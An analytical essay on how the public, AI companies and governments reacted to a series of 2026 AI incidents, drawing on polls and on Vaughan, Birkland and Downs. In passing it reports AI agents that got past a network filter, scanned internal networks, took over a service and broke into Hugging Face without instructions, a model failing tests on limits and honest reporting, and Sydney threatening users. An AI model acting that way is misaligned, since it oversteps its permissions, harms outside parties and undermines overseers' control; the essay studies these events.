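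The big increases came earlier. Pew's figure jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few people had heard of anybody dying after using it. Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026. That year included the Raine lawsuit, Tumbler Ridge and Minab, so news about harms may have contributed to the rise.

Fear for jobs is at least as good an explanation. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between the same two Quinnipiac polls, and Gallup found a smaller rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% two years before, and that most were more concerned than excited about AI for the first time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic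 about it in other ways. Most of these questions don't separate the two causes of concern, so growing fear of unemployment could hide a weakening reaction to accidents.

### Two false trends

In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In late September the figure was 64% in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The difference may come from the polls' methods rather than from the public losing interest. YouGov surveys volunteers, while AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel, and a seven-point difference between such methods isn't unusual.

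In an October Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is 18 points above the 39% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the gap isn't good evidence that opinion turned against AI that sharply in a few weeks. About half the people in the September poll were unsure or didn't answer, while hardly anybody was undecided in October, when another 42% called AI good for society.

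Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Repeated AI incidents alone can't easily explain this difference, because both groups lived through the same ones.

People may be adopting the views of politicians they trust. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats may also read different news and so hear about different incidents.

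### High worry, low priority

Worry about AI doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues.

About 2% of voters were in both groups. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the share of all voters who did. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

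The "don't care" in Jain's title is a slight overstatement. A woman who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 50 years can reasonably name the cost of living first if her rent is due on Friday. She may also doubt that any candidate would act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### A weaker reaction each time

Steady worry in these polls doesn't rule out habituation, because the polls measure how worried people are overall, while habituation means reacting less strongly to each new event. Suppose the first break-in by AI agents alarms six people in every hundred who weren't alarmed before, the second alarms three more, and the third alarms one more. The reaction to each break-in has shrunk by five sixths, but the number of alarmed people has risen by ten in every hundred.

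Even the shrinking might not be habituation, since the third break-in would have fewer calm people left to alarm.

A better test would be to count news stories and web searches in the week after each of the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, adjusting for how serious the incident was and what else was in the news. A steady decline would be consistent with habituation, but also with editors deciding that a fourth break-in was no longer news, even if readers were still as alarmed as before.

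After each new break-in, pollsters could describe it to a randomly chosen half of their sample before asking everyone about AI. If the description made less difference each time, that would suggest people were reacting less. Campaigners use this method, called message testing, to choose their wording. Pollsters could also use it to check whether calling a break-in a disaster that almost happened makes people more cautious about AI, as that framing did with hurricanes.

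### What companies stopped

Companies reacted to the incidents more visibly than the public did. Axios reported in August that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

Accounts differ about which incident caused the September pause. OpenAI's report cited an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both could have mattered, because a company that already knows about several incidents may pause after one more, even a small one.

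OpenAI also decided not to release a new model in its Astra series as planned. According to Playtech's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și efectele negative*, a Romanian news article, internal tests had found problems with how the model kept to users' limits, got authorisation for its actions and reported what it had done. OpenAI was reacting to test results rather than to harm.

A pause is better evidence of concern than a statement, because the company loses time and money by pausing. But OpenAI decided what to pause and will decide when to resume, and outsiders can't easily check either decision.

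The calls for a wider slowdown are harder to attribute to an incident. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems, and Altman agreed, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. Amodei had worried about the pace of AI for years, so the summer's incidents may have affected his timing more than his opinion. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be good.

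### What governments did

The federal government did much less. On 29 September Trump summoned the heads of the main AI companies to the White House. They made a voluntary agreement to police themselves, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Trump had already said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called people who raised safety concerns traitors.

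Few Americans wanted so little regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how Trump was handling AI. Congress did not act quickly either, partly because the House was in recess until November.

| Response | What came before it | Link to an incident |
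|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Misbehaviour by its own agents | Strong |
| OpenAI's decision to withhold an Astra model | Failures in internal tests | None needed |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | Years of warnings and a summer of incidents | Loose |
| The White House agreement | The same incidents, and public warnings from AI companies | Loose |
| California's and New York's AI laws | Several years of argument about future dangers | None to the July break-in, which came later |

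Legislators wrote the two state laws without waiting for a disaster. California's governor signed SB 53 ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The O-rings on the space shuttle

OpenAI's pauses came only after its staff had let the hacking tests continue through several alerts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied similar decisions at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it had stiffened in the very cold morning air.

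NASA's engineers had known for years that the joints weren't working as designed. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, and there was a second ring behind the first. So they classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

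Engineers came to expect damage that had once surprised them. When a flight in 1985 came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had accepted before. Later that year, after gas had burned through a primary O-ring, NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. On the night before the Challenger disaster, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company withdrew its advice.

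Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to meet a schedule. They held the required reviews and filled in the forms, and each review raised the limit of acceptable damage a little. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedules and budgets mattered mainly because they shaped what seemed reasonable to everyone involved, so nobody had to decide to gamble with the crew's lives.

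### Does it fit OpenAI?

OpenAI's staff advised on 27 June against stopping the hacking tests, which fits Vaughan's account well. They had found out why agents were scanning the internal network, and seem to have felt that knowing the reason made the scanning safe. NASA's engineers made much the same mistake. Once they understood why hot gas reached the rings, they were more confident that they could tolerate it.

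The decision to resume testing on 7 July also fits, because staff repaired the service that the agents had taken over and then carried on testing. The warning in late May fits less well. The leaders who later handled the July alert hadn't grasped the warning's significance, and people can't come to accept a danger they haven't understood. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits the warning better. It means that the way an organisation divides up its work keeps information from the people who need it.

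OpenAI also had only about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in, whereas NASA had more than four years and two dozen flights to get used to damaged rings. Six weeks is long enough for bad decisions, but with so few of them, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's standards were slipping or had never been clear.

OpenAI's later pauses don't rule out normalisation, because an organisation can correct a deviation that killed people and go on accepting a different one. After Challenger, NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months and redesigned the joint. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

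An auditor could check for this at an AI company by tracking whether the number of alerts needed to stop a test rises over time, and whether the company rewrites safety limits soon after a model exceeds them. A company may have good reasons to revise a limit, but if every revision permitted what the latest model had just done, Vaughan's explanation would be hard to reject.

### "Some bad things"

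On 4 October Politico published an interview in which Sam Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. According to the Daily Beast, which gives the fullest context, Altman was explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, and said he preferred lighter regulation. He wouldn't restrict AI enough to guarantee no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he thought people would do far more good than harm with it. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

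Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* reported this last point as a statement that Altman does not believe in catastrophic risks. That seems to be a misreading, because his distinction makes sense only if he thinks such risks are real.

Critics were furious about Altman's remark. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it "freaking insane", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman should not be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Altman meant mass unemployment, a surveillance state or extinction. Including extinction was unfair, because Altman had ruled out that kind of catastrophe.

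The anger suggests that these critics, at least, had not grown used to AI harms. But most of them already distrusted the industry, and politically active people routinely respond to quotations, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people who only glanced at the headline felt.

Altman's basic position is ordinary, since any government that allows cars accepts some road deaths, and any bank that lets customers send money instantly accepts some fraud. Pritzker's is the stronger objection, because the people who would suffer the harm are mostly not the people who would profit, and nobody has asked them. Drivers accept some of the danger themselves, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

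Altman's remark is not an example of the normalisation of deviance either, because he stated his standard openly, where anyone could criticise it, while NASA's managers did not notice how far theirs had moved. He was also talking mainly about harm that other people do with AI, not about his own company departing from its rules.

Altman distinguishes between types of harm but does not say where one ends and another begins. He considers "major hacks" acceptable and a "serious loss of control" unacceptable, but the break-in at Hugging Face was a hack by agents that OpenAI had lost track of. If he counts that break-in as acceptable, the next, larger one might seem acceptable too, because it would differ only in degree.

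### Can a warning shot persuade anyone?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a term for a limited event expected to alert people to a larger danger. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees with the many people who worry about AI and assume that such events will eventually make governments act. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". Nothing terrible happens in a true warning shot, so anyone who wasn't worried can treat it as a minor bug. He thinks people who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them.

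Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Sydney threatened users but had no power to carry out the threats, so the public treated it as a joke, and Microsoft patched the chatbot. When later models could be made to behave in the same way, people no longer found it newsworthy. Gwern compares this reaction to adults laughing when a small child threatens to kill someone. The adults know that children nearly always grow up to be decent people, but nobody knows this about AI.

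Gwern is right that people have to interpret events, but his argument is weaker for people who commit in advance to a response. A senator could have said in 2025 that he would vote for mandatory audits if AI agents ever broke into an outside company without instructions. That commitment would not have been circular, and we could have seen in July 2026 whether he meant it. From Gwern's argument, one would also expect OpenAI to dismiss the break-in as a bug. OpenAI did blame a badly designed test, but it also said that its models were approaching the point where they could really escape control.

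Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take a position close to Gwern's. They argue that an event mainly persuades people who already have an idea of the danger that the event seems to confirm. Everyone else sees a confusing story with several possible culprits. If AI systems began killing hospital patients, the first reports might blame a power cut in one city and a software update in another, and the public might have moved on by the time investigators found the common cause. They conclude that campaigners have to persuade people before a disaster happens, and that hoping for one is both callous and useless.

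Others have tried to work out which events might succeed. People would have to feel the harm, and it would have to be sudden and surprising enough to make them reconsider. They would also have to blame AI, want less of it as a result, and still have time to act. By December, several events of 2026 had met some of these conditions, but none had met all of them.

| Event | Did ordinary people feel it? | How strong is the link to AI? |
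|---|---|---|
| School strike in Minab | Yes, more than 150 people died | Weak, and it rests on unnamed officials |
| Nationwide flight stoppage of 13 November | Yes, it affected over 1.5 million passengers | None found |
| Deaths after conversations with chatbots | Yes, but one family or town at a time | AI was clearly involved, but its share in the cause is disputed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Very strong |

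The events that affected the most people had the weakest links to AI, and the event with the strongest link injured nobody. This may be partly coincidence, since there are only four events, but it is also because investigators can establish AI's role most easily when an incident is contained and has complete logs. Incidents during war or mass confusion tend to be widespread and poorly recorded.

Blaming AI for harm doesn't always make people want less of it. After the attack on the European Commission, an obvious response for other institutions would be to buy AI tools that find weaknesses in their systems before an attacker does. Officers who hear that Maven can suggest a thousand targets in a day may well want the same for their own army.

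A more hopeful argument is that governments don't need a disaster to take a deadly technology seriously, but understanding a danger early doesn't necessarily lead to restraint. American and British leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had built one, and they responded by building it as fast as they could.

### When disasters have changed laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such events focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defines them roughly as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress to see what people discussed afterwards.

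The response to a disaster depended heavily on whether anyone had proposals ready. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to hearings with proposals for safer buildings. No comparable group pressed for prevention after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. Oil spills led to the clearest success. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Proposals already existed, and the spill made it embarrassing to keep blocking them, so Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

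Birkland's evidence is strong that events changed what Congress discussed. It is weaker on whether they caused laws, because we can't know what Congress would have passed in 1990 without the Exxon Valdez spill. The events he studied also did visible damage, often in one region whose representatives had to respond. The incident involving Hugging Face's servers gave no region's representatives a similar reason to respond.

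AI most resembles his example of nuclear power, where an industry and its organised opponents were already fighting before the accident at Three Mile Island. Opponents then cited the partial meltdown as evidence for their side, while supporters cited how little radiation had escaped. Similarly, people can describe the July break-in as agents attacking a company without being told to, or as a faulty test that injured no one.

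Birkland's findings also suggest that both sides of the warning-shot argument pay too much attention to persuasion. Most Americans already want independent safety standards, but few base their vote on the issue. An event could matter a great deal without changing anyone's mind if it led voters to rank AI second among their concerns instead of tenth for the few months when Congress was considering a bill.

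### Whether the attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that such attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle in five stages. At first, only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people enthusiastically assume that somebody can solve it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem. Interest then declines, and finally settles at a low level with occasional revivals.

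Downs thought this would happen to problems that seriously harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and stop being exciting. He argued from American examples such as pollution and measured nothing, so his cycle is better as a description to compare events with than as a law.

AI partly fits his third stage, because people have noticed that a solution would mean giving something up. In Ipsos's October survey, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, although most thought it was bad for society. CBS News found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, largely because they thought the United States had to compete with China.

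On the other hand, Pew's measure of concern has stayed at 50% or above since 2023, with no sign of the decline that Downs described. This is weak evidence against him, because he was writing about attention, and people can tell pollsters for decades that they are worried about a subject they otherwise don't think about. The share of voters who put AI among their top two issues, which was 6% in June, is a closer measure of attention, and asking them again after the summer's incidents would be a much better test. The fear of losing jobs could also break the cycle. If AI put a large part of the workforce out of work, the problem would no longer affect only a minority, and people would be aware of it even without news coverage.

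Downs thought the excitement did some lasting good, because governments set up agencies and programmes while people are paying attention, and these often keep working after the public loses interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, near the height of the enthusiasm he was describing, and still regulates pollution. The White House agreement of September 2026 leaves AI companies to police themselves, so if public attention fades, the rules that remain will mostly be those the states have passed.
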